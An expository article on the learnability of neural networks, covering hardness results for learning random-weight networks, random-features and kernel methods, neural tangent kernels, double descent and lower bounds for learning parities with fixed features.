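# Random-weight neural networks and the difficulty of learning neural network functions

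## What is a random-weight network, and what would it mean to learn one?

A random-weight network is a neural network whose weights are drawn from a fixed probability distribution, typically as independent Gaussian numbers, without using any data. Learning theorists use such networks in two ways. One is as part of the learner, where the hidden neurons keep their random weights and only the last layer is fitted to data. The other is as the function to be learned, where the question is whether any algorithm can predict the network's outputs from examples without being given the weights.

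Researchers study random networks as learning targets because of a mismatch between theory and practice. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every small neural network, even if the networks have only one hidden layer, yet engineers routinely train far larger ones. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) looked for an explanation in practical techniques, such as training a network larger than the task needs. Another possible explanation is that the unlearnable networks have unusual, contrived weights, while a typical network is easy to learn. Testing that idea requires a definition of "typical", and the obvious choice is a network with randomly drawn weights. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) counted a property of the weights as natural if a randomly drawn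 network has it with high probability. If most random networks are hard to learn, then no natural property of the weights is enough to make learning easy.

### Networks and their random weights

A feedforward network sends its input through a series of layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the numbers arriving from the layer before, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. Common activations are the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(0, z), and the sign function, which returns +1 or −1. Many hardness proofs use the threshold function, which returns 1 or 0 and does the same job as the sign. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. Depth counts the layers of neurons after the input, including the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. With d inputs and m hidden neurons, such a network computes

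f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where σ is the activation, wᵢ is the list of d weights entering hidden neuron i, bᵢ is its bias and aᵢ is its output weight. For yes-or-no labels one takes the sign of f(x).

Xavier initialisation, the usual way to choose random weights, draws each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. This keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. For example, if every input is +1 or −1, a neuron's weighted sum has variance d × (1/d) = 1 for any d.

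Livni and colleagues give a simple example of random weights in the learner. Suppose there are a thousand labelled examples and a hidden layer of at least a thousand randomly weighted neurons. The neurons' responses to the different examples will generally be linearly independent, so some setting of the output weights reproduces every label exactly. Finding that setting while the hidden weights stay fixed is a convex problem that can be solved quickly, wherever the inputs and labels come from. But the paper also points out that a network this large will overfit, so it may do badly on new examples.

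Suppose someone randomly draws the 5,000 hidden weights and 50 output weights of a depth-2 target network with 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons. The learner, which need not be a neural network, receives pairs of inputs and outputs from the target and must predict its outputs for new inputs. The learner may know the architecture and the distribution of the weights, but not the weights themselves. Who chooses the input distribution also matters a great deal. It might be Gaussian and fixed before anyone draws the network, or an adversary might choose it after inspecting the weights. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) distinguish this second setting from their own in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*.

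### What counts as learning

The standard definition of learning is Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" or PAC model of 1984. An unknown target function f belongs to a known class, and the learner receives independent examples (x, f(x)) with x drawn from a distribution D over inputs. The learner returns a predictor h, whose error is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) for a fresh x from D. For real-valued outputs, the error is usually the average squared difference between h(x) and f(x) instead. Given any ε and δ, the learner must achieve error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of inputs, 1/ε and 1/δ, and if h is quick to evaluate.

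Lack of data is rarely the obstacle to learning a network. The number of examples needed to learn a threshold network grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so a learner with unlimited computing time could search through all settings of the weights and keep one that fits the examples. It is an open question whether any method is much faster than this search.

A *proper* learner must return a predictor of the target's own form, such as a network with the same architecture, while an *improper* learner may return any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently. A problem can be tractable for an improper learner but intractable for a proper one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of formulas that are an OR of three ANDs. Finding a formula of this form from examples is intractable under a standard complexity assumption. But every such formula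 is equivalent to an AND of many small clauses, each an OR of three conditions, one taken from each of the original ANDs. An improper learner can start with every possible three-condition clause, remove each clause that a positive example violates, and return the AND of the rest. This never removes a clause of the target. The resulting predictor may be very large, but it predicts well once there are enough examples.

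*Distribution-free* learning must succeed for every D, even one chosen by an adversary. *Distribution-specific* learning need only succeed for one known D, such as independent standard Gaussian coordinates. Of these settings, a hardness proof is strongest for improper, distribution-specific learning, because the learner knows D and need not output a network from the class being learned.

### Statistical queries and gradient descent

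A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn some class has to rely on an unproved assumption, because an unconditional proof would settle famous open questions in complexity theory. One can avoid the assumption by restricting the algorithm. In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Michael Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy data, the learner never receives individual examples. It submits a function φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives a number within some tolerance τ of the average of φ over the data distribution. The number of queries stands in for running time. Tiegel (2026) explains in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that 1/τ² stands in for the number of examples, since estimating an average to accuracy τ takes roughly that many. With correlational statistical queries (CSQs), the learner can request only the average of yφ(x),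 the correlation between the label and some function of the input.

Correlational queries matter because of what happens when one differentiates the squared error. If the model computes h(x) with weights θ, the gradient of the average of (h(x) − y)² is

2 E[h(x)∇h(x)] − 2 E[y∇h(x)],

where E denotes the average over the data and ∇h(x) lists the derivatives of h(x) with respect to the weights. The left-hand term contains no labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can work it out unaided. The right-hand term is a list of label correlations, one for each weight. Everything that gradient descent finds out about the target at a given step therefore comes from correlational queries. Zhao turns the resemblance into a theorem for a version of gradient descent that uses exact averages and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to each update. With p weights and T steps, queries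 of tolerance about δs/(T√p) reproduce the entire course of training, except with probability δ. A lower bound for correlational queries then applies to this kind of training as well.

In practice, though, training averages over a small batch of examples, which can reveal information about individual examples that a coarse average would hide. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how this effect depends on the batch size b and the precision ρ to which the computer records each gradient entry. For n inputs, once b is well above log(n)/ρ², gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries can. Once b is below 1/(8ρ), gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any efficient algorithm that learns from examples. With ten bits of precision, ρ is 1/1024 and the lower boundary is a batch of 128, which is an ordinary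 size. The simulation needs a network built for the purpose, so the result does not mean that ordinary training is this powerful, but it does mean that an SQ lower bound doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. The gap between queries and examples can be large. For parity functions, which multiply together a hidden subset of ±1 inputs, elementary algebra on noiseless examples finds the subset quickly, while SQ algorithms need exponentially many queries or exponentially fine tolerance.

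### Degree under Gaussian inputs

Hermite polynomials are a standard way to split a function of Gaussian inputs into simple and complicated parts. There is one for each degree, starting with h₀(t) = 1, h₁(t) = t and h₂(t) = (t² − 1)/√2. When t is a standard Gaussian number, they are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero, and each has mean square 1. An activation such as ReLU equals a weighted sum c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, and the squares of the coefficients add up to the mean square of the function, so we can measure the share of the function at each degree. For ReLU, degrees 0, 1 and 2 hold about 32, 50 and 16 per cent, and all the higher degrees together hold the remaining 2 per cent. Functions of d inputs split in the same way, into products of Hermite polynomials in the separate coordinates. Degree is then a rough measure of how hard a function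 is to learn, because there are about dᵏ/k! products of degree k, and a learner that must estimate a coefficient for each has more work to do as that number grows.

Even when the inputs are benign, an adversary who controls the weights can make a network hard to learn by leaving it only high-degree components. Zhao's construction picks r of the d coordinates in secret and uses 2ʳ hidden neurons, one for each pattern of plus and minus signs on those coordinates. Each neuron's output weight is the product of the signs in its pattern, +1 or −1. Summing the neurons cancels every component that leaves out even one chosen coordinate, so nothing below degree r remains. With 1,000 inputs and 1,024 ReLU neurons, r is 10, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible secret choices. The networks for different choices are orthogonal, so only a few of them can noticeably affect the answer to any one correlational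 query. For networks of m neurons, any CSQ learner therefore needs either a number of queries that grows like d to a power proportional to log m or a correspondingly small tolerance.

### Hardness in the worst case

An early paper, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), studies a network of two hidden threshold neurons feeding one output neuron. It proves that deciding whether some setting of the weights fits a given list of examples is NP-complete. The proof reduces another problem to this one, that of deciding whether a set can be split in two so that no subset on a given list falls wholly on one side. Elements of the set become negative examples, listed subsets become positive examples, and the two hidden neurons determine the two halves.

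This hardness result applies to proper learning, and Blum and Rivest showed that fitting a different kind of model can sometimes avoid it. If the output neuron computes an exclusive-or and the inputs can take three values, fitting the three-node network is again NP-complete. But a single neuron that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any set of examples that the exclusive-or network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time.

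*Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2006) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, larger networks are hard to learn even if the learner's predictor can take any form. A halfspace is the region on one side of a flat boundary, which a single threshold neuron can recognise. A depth-2 network can recognise the intersection of several halfspaces by having its output neuron fire only when all the hidden neurons do. The proof uses public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt random bits with a public key, and each ciphertext together with its bit is a labelled example of the decryption function. A learner that predicted the bits of fresh ciphertexts even slightly better than chance would break the code. The paper shows that a learner for intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any constant ε > 0, would break a code whose security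 depends on the difficulty of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. The result extends to ReLU networks because max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) agrees with a threshold everywhere except between 0 and 1, so two ReLU neurons can replace each threshold neuron.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They assumed that no efficient algorithm can certify that random logical formulas of a certain kind have no solution. An efficient learner can return only a limited number of different predictors, and if the labels are close to coin flips, all of those predictors are likely to do badly. Running the learner and checking its error therefore tests whether data has structure. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz converted formulas into data so that this test would certify that the formulas have no solution,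 which contradicts their assumption. Their result covers any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log n. Under their assumption, no efficient learner can beat random guessing by even 1/n^c, for any constant c.

Later work has proved hardness for fewer halfspaces. Tiegel proved it, under a stronger lattice assumption, for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log log N in N dimensions. For just two halfspaces and arbitrary inputs, no one has found an efficient improper learner or evidence that none exists.

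*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026) extends the hardness results to functions that look even simpler. A κ-junta is a function of N bits that depends on only κ of them, and the learner does not know which ones. Trying every possible set of κ bits takes time N^O(κ). Vardi, who worked with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, assumes that distinguishing noisy linear equations in n unknowns from pure noise takes time exponential in n. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns κ-juntas under arbitrary inputs once κ grows faster than log log N × log log log N, and the same is true of decision trees with up to 2^κ leaves. A depth-2 network can compute any κ-junta with at most 2^κ hidden neurons, one for each setting of the relevant bits that the junta accepts, so small networks are also hard to learn under this assumption. It remains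 open whether juntas are still hard to learn when the inputs are uniformly random bits.

### From the worst case to a typical network

All these theorems show that for every efficient algorithm, there is at least one target and one input distribution on which it fails. The theorems do not establish how common such targets are. In the cryptographic proofs, the target contains a secret key and the inputs are ciphertexts, and as Zhao remarks, encrypted random messages are nothing like natural images or language. The keys are random, so the hardness is already a kind of average-case hardness, but the average is over networks built to decrypt, which independent Gaussian weights would practically never produce. Such weights would also practically never produce the high-degree construction, whose output signs follow a strict pattern.

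Restricting the inputs is not enough to make networks easy to learn if an adversary still sets the weights. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) recounts a proof, under another cryptographic assumption, that depth-2 networks are hard to learn even from uniformly random bits. Drawing the weights at random stops the adversary from choosing the network, but the adversary may still choose the inputs after seeing the weights. Daniely and Vardi proved that random depth-2 networks are hard to learn in this setting. If the inputs are instead fixed as Gaussian before the weights are drawn, the adversary can no longer tailor them to the network.

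## How well can a learner do if its hidden weights stay random?

When the random weights belong to the learner, the target may be any function. Such a learner can fit its training labels exactly if it has enough neurons, as the example from Livni and colleagues showed, but its accuracy on new inputs depends on the target and the input distribution. Some of the guarantees below hold for every input distribution. The most precise ones assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, so nobody has tailored them to the learner's weights.

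### Fitting only the output layer

The idea is an old one, since the earliest neural networks already had a bottom layer of randomly connected units. Its modern form comes from Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007) and its sequel, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008). Given n labelled examples (xⱼ, yⱼ), the algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw m weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ independently from a chosen distribution, such as a Gaussian.
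2. For each example, compute the outputs of the m hidden neurons, σ(w₁·xⱼ), …, σ(wₘ·xⱼ). These are the random features, and together they form a table Z with n rows and m columns.
3. Find the output weights a₁, …, aₘ that minimise the sum of squared errors on the examples plus a penalty λ(a₁² + … + aₘ²).
4. For a new input x, predict a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Step 3 is a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The predictions are linear in the output weights, so the squared error is a convex quadratic function of them. Adding the penalty makes the function curve upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum. Setting the gradient to zero gives m linear equations in m unknowns, (ZᵀZ + λI)a = Zᵀy, which a computer can solve directly.

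The training problem is no longer convex once the hidden weights can change too. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their output weights, leaves the network's function unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has many equally good copies. If the problem were convex, the point halfway between two minima would also be a minimum, but averaging two of these copies usually gives a much worse network.

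### The kernel behind the features

Consider two inputs x and x′, and multiply each neuron's response to x by its response to x′. The average of these products over the m neurons is an average of independent random draws, so it approaches its expected value,

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x)σ(w·x′)],

as m grows. This function k is the kernel of the random features, and it measures how similarly a random neuron responds to the two inputs. The average of m independent draws typically misses its expected value by an amount proportional to 1/√m. For the sinusoidal features that Rahimi and Recht used, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2exp(−mε²/2). With 1,000 draws, an error of 0.1 or more therefore has a probability of at most 1.4 per cent.

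Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), worked out the kernel for ReLU neurons. For inputs of length 1 at an angle θ to each other, and standard Gaussian weights without biases, it is

k(x, x′) = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π.

The same formula holds for inputs of length √d under Xavier initialisation. When θ is 0 degrees, the kernel is 1/2, the mean square of a ReLU neuron's output. At 90 degrees, the two weighted sums are independent and each response averages 1/√(2π), so the kernel is 1/(2π), or about 0.159. At 180 degrees, the kernel is zero because a neuron that responds to x cannot respond to −x. For perpendicular inputs, 100 random neurons estimate the kernel with a typical error of 0.047, and 10,000 neurons with a typical error of 0.0047.

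Ridge regression uses the features only through these products, so its solution has the form c₁k(x₁, x) + … + cₙk(xₙ, x), where the coefficients solve n linear equations involving the n × n table of kernel values. This makes it possible to fit a random layer of infinite width exactly, without drawing any neurons. Rahimi and Recht went the other way, from kernels to random features. Kernel methods were already popular, but their tables become unmanageable for large datasets, with 250 billion entries for half a million examples. Random features replace the large table with a much narrower one.

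Random features could cut training time from hours to minutes. On a dataset of 522,000 examples of forest cover, a support vector machine, the standard kernel classifier of the time, took 44 hours to reach an error of 2.2 per cent. Random features that record which cell of a randomly placed grid an input falls into reached the same error in 25 minutes. Random sinusoidal features still had an error of 11.6 per cent after 71 minutes, so the choice of random features can matter a great deal.

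### Which functions are within reach

A random layer of infinite width computes functions of the form f(x) = E[g(w)σ(w·x)], where g(w) is the output weight on neurons with hidden weights w. Different choices of g can produce the same f, and the norm of f is the smallest root mean square among them. The functions with a finite norm make up the kernel's space (a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space").

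Functions of small norm are easy to approximate with finitely many neurons. If we draw m neurons and give neuron i the output weight g(wᵢ)/m, the network's output is an average of m independent draws with expected value f(x). Its error is therefore proportional to the size of g and shrinks like 1/√m. Regression does not require g as an input, because it searches over all possible output weights.

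*Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* turns this argument into a guarantee about new examples. Suppose no feature exceeds 1 in size, and consider the functions for which g never exceeds some constant C. With high probability, the learner's expected loss exceeds that of the best such function by at most a constant times C(1/√n + 1/√m). The bound depends on the number of examples and the number of neurons in the same way, so halving it takes four times as many of both.

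The guarantee holds for every input distribution, and the number of inputs d does not appear in it. It is consistent with the hardness theorems for distribution-free learning because C can be enormous even for a simple target. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) cites a proof that, for Gaussian inputs, random features may need exponentially many neurons or exponentially large output weights to approximate a single ReLU neuron.

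Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019) proved in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that random ReLU features are universal. For any continuous target on a bounded set of inputs and any desired accuracy, enough randomly drawn neurons can, with high probability, approximate the target that closely. The distribution of the weights hardly matters as long as every direction is possible. A version of the algorithm that caps the sum of squared output weights is also universally consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible as the examples and neurons increase and the cap loosens. But the theorem doesn't give a rate, so the required number of neurons could be astronomical.

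Universality also requires the neurons to have biases. Without a bias, a ReLU neuron computes max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2, where u is its weighted sum. This is a linear function plus an even one, and so is any sum of such neurons. A cubic such as x₁³ − 3x₁ is odd but not linear, so no bias-free layer, however wide, can approximate it on a sphere.

### How many neurons each degree needs

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, calculated how many neurons are enough when the inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d and the neurons' weight vectors point in uniformly random directions. They split the target into polynomial components by degree, much as Hermite polynomials do for Gaussian inputs. With unlimited examples and a number of neurons m well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, random features fit the components up to degree k almost perfectly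 and miss the higher-degree ones. The error therefore falls in steps as log m/log d increases, with a drop near each whole number.

A rough counting argument explains why. There are about dᵏ/k! independent polynomials of degree k, and m fixed features span at most m dimensions. Because the neurons' directions are random, the features are no better suited to the few polynomials in the target than to the others, so they must cover nearly all the degree-k polynomials.

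The number of examples limits learning in the same way. With infinitely many neurons and a number of examples well between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, kernel ridge regression learns the components up to degree k. No method based on a kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs can do better.

The table below shows what this means for d = 1,000. The last column gives the percentage of the target's mean square that lies above each degree when the target is a single ReLU neuron. The learner's neurons should have a bias so that they have components of every degree.

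| Degree k | Independent polynomials of degree k | Part of a ReLU neuron above degree k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 170 million | 2.3% |
| 4 | 42 billion | 0.9% |

With around 30,000 random neurons, the learner can fit the constant and linear parts of this target but misses the remaining 18 per cent. About 30 million neurons reduce the error to around 2 per cent. Adding more barely helps after that, because a ReLU neuron has no degree-3 component and fitting its degree-4 component would take at least tens of billions of random neurons. These numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the theorem gives the growth rate for large d rather than exact thresholds.

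The effect already appears in Ghorbani and colleagues' simulations with 20 to 100 inputs. Their target adds the squares of half the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the other half. Random features did no better on it than always predicting the same constant.

The theorem covers inputs on the sphere, but Gaussian inputs should behave much the same way, because nearly all Gaussian vectors in high dimensions have almost the same length. With 1,000 inputs, the typical length is 31.6, give or take 0.7. Real data may be easier to learn from. If the target depends mainly on a few known directions, it helps to draw the neurons' weights along those directions. Ghorbani and colleagues also suggest that if the inputs lie close to a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions, the smaller dimension might determine how many neurons are needed. The pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated,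 so the count for a sphere may be much higher than images require.

### When there are more neurons than examples

Livni and colleagues warned that a random layer large enough to fit every label will overfit. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, showed that overfitting is worst when the number of neurons is close to the number of examples. They derived an exact formula for the test error as m, n and d grow in fixed proportion, again for inputs uniform on a sphere.

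In one example, the target is linear and noiseless, the neurons are ReLUs, there are three times as many training examples as inputs, and the ridge penalty is almost zero. As the number of neurons increases, the test error falls, rises sharply when there are about as many neurons as training examples, and then falls again. Researchers call this pattern "double descent". With 1,000 inputs and 3,000 training examples, the peak would come at 3,000 neurons.

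The peak arises because, when m = n, generally only one setting of the output weights fits all the labels, and it often includes huge weights of opposite signs. Their contributions cancel out on the training examples but not elsewhere. With far more neurons than examples, many settings fit the labels, and a tiny ridge penalty selects the one with the smallest weights. A larger penalty also lowers the peak. With the best λ for each m, the peak vanishes and the test error falls steadily as neurons are added. For any fixed λ, the error was lowest in the limit of very many neurons.

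The best ridge penalty λ is close to zero when the linear part of the target is strong enough relative to the noise and the nonlinear part. A wide random layer then supplies a penalty of its own. In high dimensions, randomly chosen inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, so the diagonal entries in the table of ReLU kernel values are about 0.5 and the others are about 0.159. Ridge regression adds λ to the diagonal, and the gap of 0.34 has nearly the same effect. Mei and Montanari call this "self-induced regularization", though they note that small variations in the off-diagonal entries complicate this account. With m and n proportional to d, the learner still captures only the linear part of the target, as the degree count predicts.

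A learner can fit its training labels quickly but have a high test error for a long time before that error also becomes small, a phenomenon known as grokking. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved in *To Grok Grokking* that this can happen with any fixed features when gradient descent fits the output weights from a random start. Their proof requires the target to be an exact linear combination of the features, but needs only mild assumptions about the input distribution.

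The update rule explains the delay. Some combinations of output weights have no effect on the predictions for the training examples, so the training error never corrects their random starting values. Only the ridge penalty shrinks these values, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, it takes about 10,000 steps to shrink them by a factor of 2.7. Reducing λ can make the delay arbitrarily long.

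### Why a very wide network can train like a fixed one

Engineers train all the layers of a network in practice, but under some conditions this gives much the same result as keeping the hidden weights random and training only the output. Mei and Montanari credit Amit Daniely's 2017 paper and earlier joint work with showing that gradient descent on a very wide network, started in a certain way, learns a function in the space of the random-features kernel, which in this context is also called the conjugate kernel. A random layer with a trained output could have represented that function, even though every layer was free to change during training.

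In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler described a related regime based on a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Take a network with one hidden layer and output

f(x) = (1/√m)(a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)),

where the output weights and the neurons' weighted sums all start at a typical size of about 1. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a steady size as the network widens. Suppose that training needs to change the output by about 1. If every neuron's weighted sum shifts by only 1/√m in the useful direction, each neuron changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and the m neurons together change it by about 1. In a network of 10,000 neurons, a shift of around 1 per cent in each is enough.

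Because the shifts are so small, a linear approximation describes training well. Write aᵢ⁰ and wᵢ⁰ for the initial weights and σ′ for the slope of the activation. Leaving out the factor 1/√m, neuron i changes the output by approximately

(aᵢ − aᵢ⁰)σ(wᵢ⁰·x) + aᵢ⁰((wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)·x)σ′(wᵢ⁰·x).

The left-hand term is the random-features model again. The right-hand term's features are the inputs multiplied by the slope of the activation, and they also depend only on the initial random weights. The whole expression is linear in the changes to the weights. For a smooth activation, the total approximation error is about 1/√m, so it shrinks to zero as the network widens. The neural tangent kernel is the kernel of both sets of features combined, and theorists call this kind of training "lazy".

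Lazy training helped explain why gradient descent succeeds on a non-convex problem. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes how the training of a sufficiently wide network closely follows that of a kernel method, which is a convex problem. A series of papers in 2018 and 2019 proved that gradient descent converges exponentially fast to a function of linearised form if the network's width exceeds a threshold that depends on the numbers of examples and inputs.

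However, a lazily trained network also has the limitations of fixed features. Ghorbani and colleagues found that with m neurons, tangent features can fit polynomials one degree higher than ordinary random features can. But there are d times as many tangent features, where d is the number of inputs, and the two do equally well with the same number of trained weights. Adding layers doesn't let the network learn from fewer examples, since the tangent kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights treats all input directions alike. With 1,000 inputs, a lazily trained network of any depth needs on the order of a billion examples to learn anything about x₁³ − 3x₁, even though this function depends on only one input.

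Whether training is lazy depends on how one scales the output. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes an alternative that replaces the factor 1/√m with 1/m. Each neuron then contributes so little that the output changes noticeably only if the neurons' weighted sums shift by about 1, about as much as their initial size. The features therefore change substantially during training, however wide the network is. Zhao remarks that theorems about lazy training may explain why very wide networks converge, but not how networks learn features.

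### Kernels and trained networks compared

Early comparisons with trained networks on images were close. In 2009, Cho and Saul compared support vector machines, using kernels derived from infinitely wide random networks, with deep belief networks, which were among the best trained deep networks at the time. They used two tasks with images of 28 × 28 pixels, chosen because deep networks had previously beaten ordinary kernel methods on them by the widest margins.

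| Task | Random-network kernels, best to worst | Ordinary kernel | Deep belief network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rectangle wider than it is tall? | 22.4–25.6% error | 24.0% | 22.5% |
| Is the white region convex? | 17.2–20.5% error | 19.1% | 18.6% |

The best kernel's lead on the rectangle task is too small to mean much, even with 50,000 test images. Its lead on the convexity task is larger, but it was the best of 18 kernels on the same test images, which exaggerates its lead. The comparison shows that kernels of random networks could match the trained networks of 2009, but it is weak evidence about today's far better networks. Researchers later derived tangent kernels for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and *The Physics of Data and Tasks* reports that these kernels also perform well on image data. Convolutional architectures have knowledge about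 images built in, so the success of these kernels does not show that a generic random layer would do as well.

There is also evidence that ordinary trained networks do not behave like their tangent kernels. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and made the corresponding change to its tangent kernel, but the prediction errors of the two did not change in the same way. They also found that the tangent kernel's errors were very close to those of a simpler kernel that does not account for training.

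Recomputing the tangent kernel after training gives a more direct test of whether the features have improved. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) did this for a network that predicts a critical temperature of materials. The network's error was 2.11 kelvin. Regression with the trained network's tangent kernel, which is a linear model on fixed features, came close at 2.24 kelvin. With the tangent kernel from the random starting weights, the error was 21.7 kelvin. All three used the same architecture, so nearly all of the tenfold difference between the two kernels must come from how training changed the hidden weights.

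The size of the gap depends on the target. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026) found in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* that the tangent kernel matched or outperformed a trained network on smooth targets. On parities of only a few inputs, an ordinary network with one hidden layer had a test error between ten thousand and a million times smaller than the kernel's.

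## What can trained hidden weights learn that random ones cannot?

Ganguli and Constantinescu found that trained networks far outperform tangent kernels on parities, which also give the simplest proof that fixed features have limits. In this section the random weights are again the learner's, either kept fixed or used as the starting point for training. The inputs are uniform bits or Gaussian numbers and are not tailored to the learner, except in a few results where their distribution makes the task easier.

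### Counting parities

Let each input x consist of d independent fair bits, written as +1 or −1. For a set S of k positions, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the bits at those positions, so its square is always 1. If S and T are different sets, χ_S(x)χ_T(x) is the parity of the bits whose positions are in exactly one of them, which averages to zero. The N = d!/(k!(d − k)!) parities of k bits are therefore orthogonal.

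Now give the learner any m features, chosen without knowledge of S. Its predictors are the linear combinations of these features, and we can build the same predictors from at most m functions e₁, e₂, … that are orthogonal to one another and have mean square 1. The best fit to χ_S then captures

(E[e₁χ_S])² + (E[e₂χ_S])² + …

of the parity's mean square. Take e₁ alone and add up (E[e₁χ_S])² over all N parities. These numbers are the squares of e₁'s components along N orthogonal directions, so they add up to at most the mean square of e₁, which is 1. With at most m such functions, the total over all the parities is at most m, and the average share captured per parity is at most m/N.

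For d = 100 and k = 5, there are N = 75,287,520 parities, so a million features capture at most about 1.3 per cent of a parity on average. Capturing half requires more than 37 million features. Extra examples and larger output weights do not help, because the bound allows for the best possible output weights. If the features are neurons with weights drawn independently from one distribution, all sets of five inputs are interchangeable, so the limit applies to each individual parity, such as x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅, on average over the draw.

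Random ReLU neurons come close to this limit when k is even. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) shows that their average squared correlation with a parity of k bits is at least of order 1/dᵏ, the same rate at which 1/N shrinks as d grows. For odd k above 1, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of d because a ReLU is nearly the sum of a linear function and an even one.

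With well-chosen hidden weights, the same parity needs only six neurons. The parity of five bits depends only on their sum, which can take six values. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that k + 1 ReLU neurons with modest weights can compute the parity of k bits exactly.

Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved a bound of this kind in *Approximate is Good Enough* for the class of all 2ⁿ parities on n bits. A learner needs at least (1 − E)2ⁿ features, even if it draws them at random, to bring the expected mean squared error down to E for every parity. For 30 bits and E = 0.5, that is about 537 million features.

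These bounds concern squared error, and a predictor can have a large squared error while its sign is almost always right. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for sign errors. Kamath and colleagues showed that proving a superpolynomial bound on sign errors for any explicitly described class would also prove that some explicit function needs depth-2 threshold circuits of superpolynomial size. The best lower bound known for such circuits when they wrote was only about n^1.5, so it may be a long time before anyone proves a comparable bound for classification.

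### A single neuron under Gaussian inputs

Fixed features can also fail on a target as simple as one ReLU neuron. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) starts with an even simpler target, the linear function w·x, where x has d dimensions and w has length 1. A learner with at most d/2 random linear features almost certainly has a mean squared error of at least 1/4, because w is unlikely to lie near the span of so few random directions. But d features are enough to learn this linear target.

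Their theorem for a ReLU neuron takes d independent standard Gaussian inputs and a matrix W whose rows are random points on the unit sphere. The features are f₁(Wx), …, f_r(Wx), where the fᵢ can be almost any functions, including the later layers of a deep network. Then, for large enough d, there is a bias b of size at most 6d⁴ + 1 such that every weight vector w of length d³ is hard in the following sense. With probability exponentially close to 1, if u₁f₁(Wx) + … + u_rf_r(Wx) matches max(0, w·x + b) to a mean squared error of 1/50 or less, then

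r × max|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴),

where c is a positive constant whose value the theorem leaves open. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore grow exponentially with d. Another version of the theorem drops the assumption that the features start with a random linear map, so it also covers tangent features and kernels. It guarantees only that some neuron of this size is out of reach, and not that all of them are.

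The proof uses a zigzag wave ψ(z), which rises and falls between −1 and 1 with a period of 4. Each change of slope takes one ReLU, and about 6d² ReLUs extend the wave far enough to cover nearly all the inputs. The target functions are ψ(w·x), where the weight vector w has length d. With d = 100 inputs, w·x has a standard deviation of 100, so the wave goes through dozens of periods across the data. Waves in different directions soon fall out of step, so they are almost uncorrelated. As with the parities, a single function cannot correlate with many nearly orthogonal targets. For any fixed function f, the squared correlation with a wave in a random direction averages at most 20e^(−cd) times the mean square of f.

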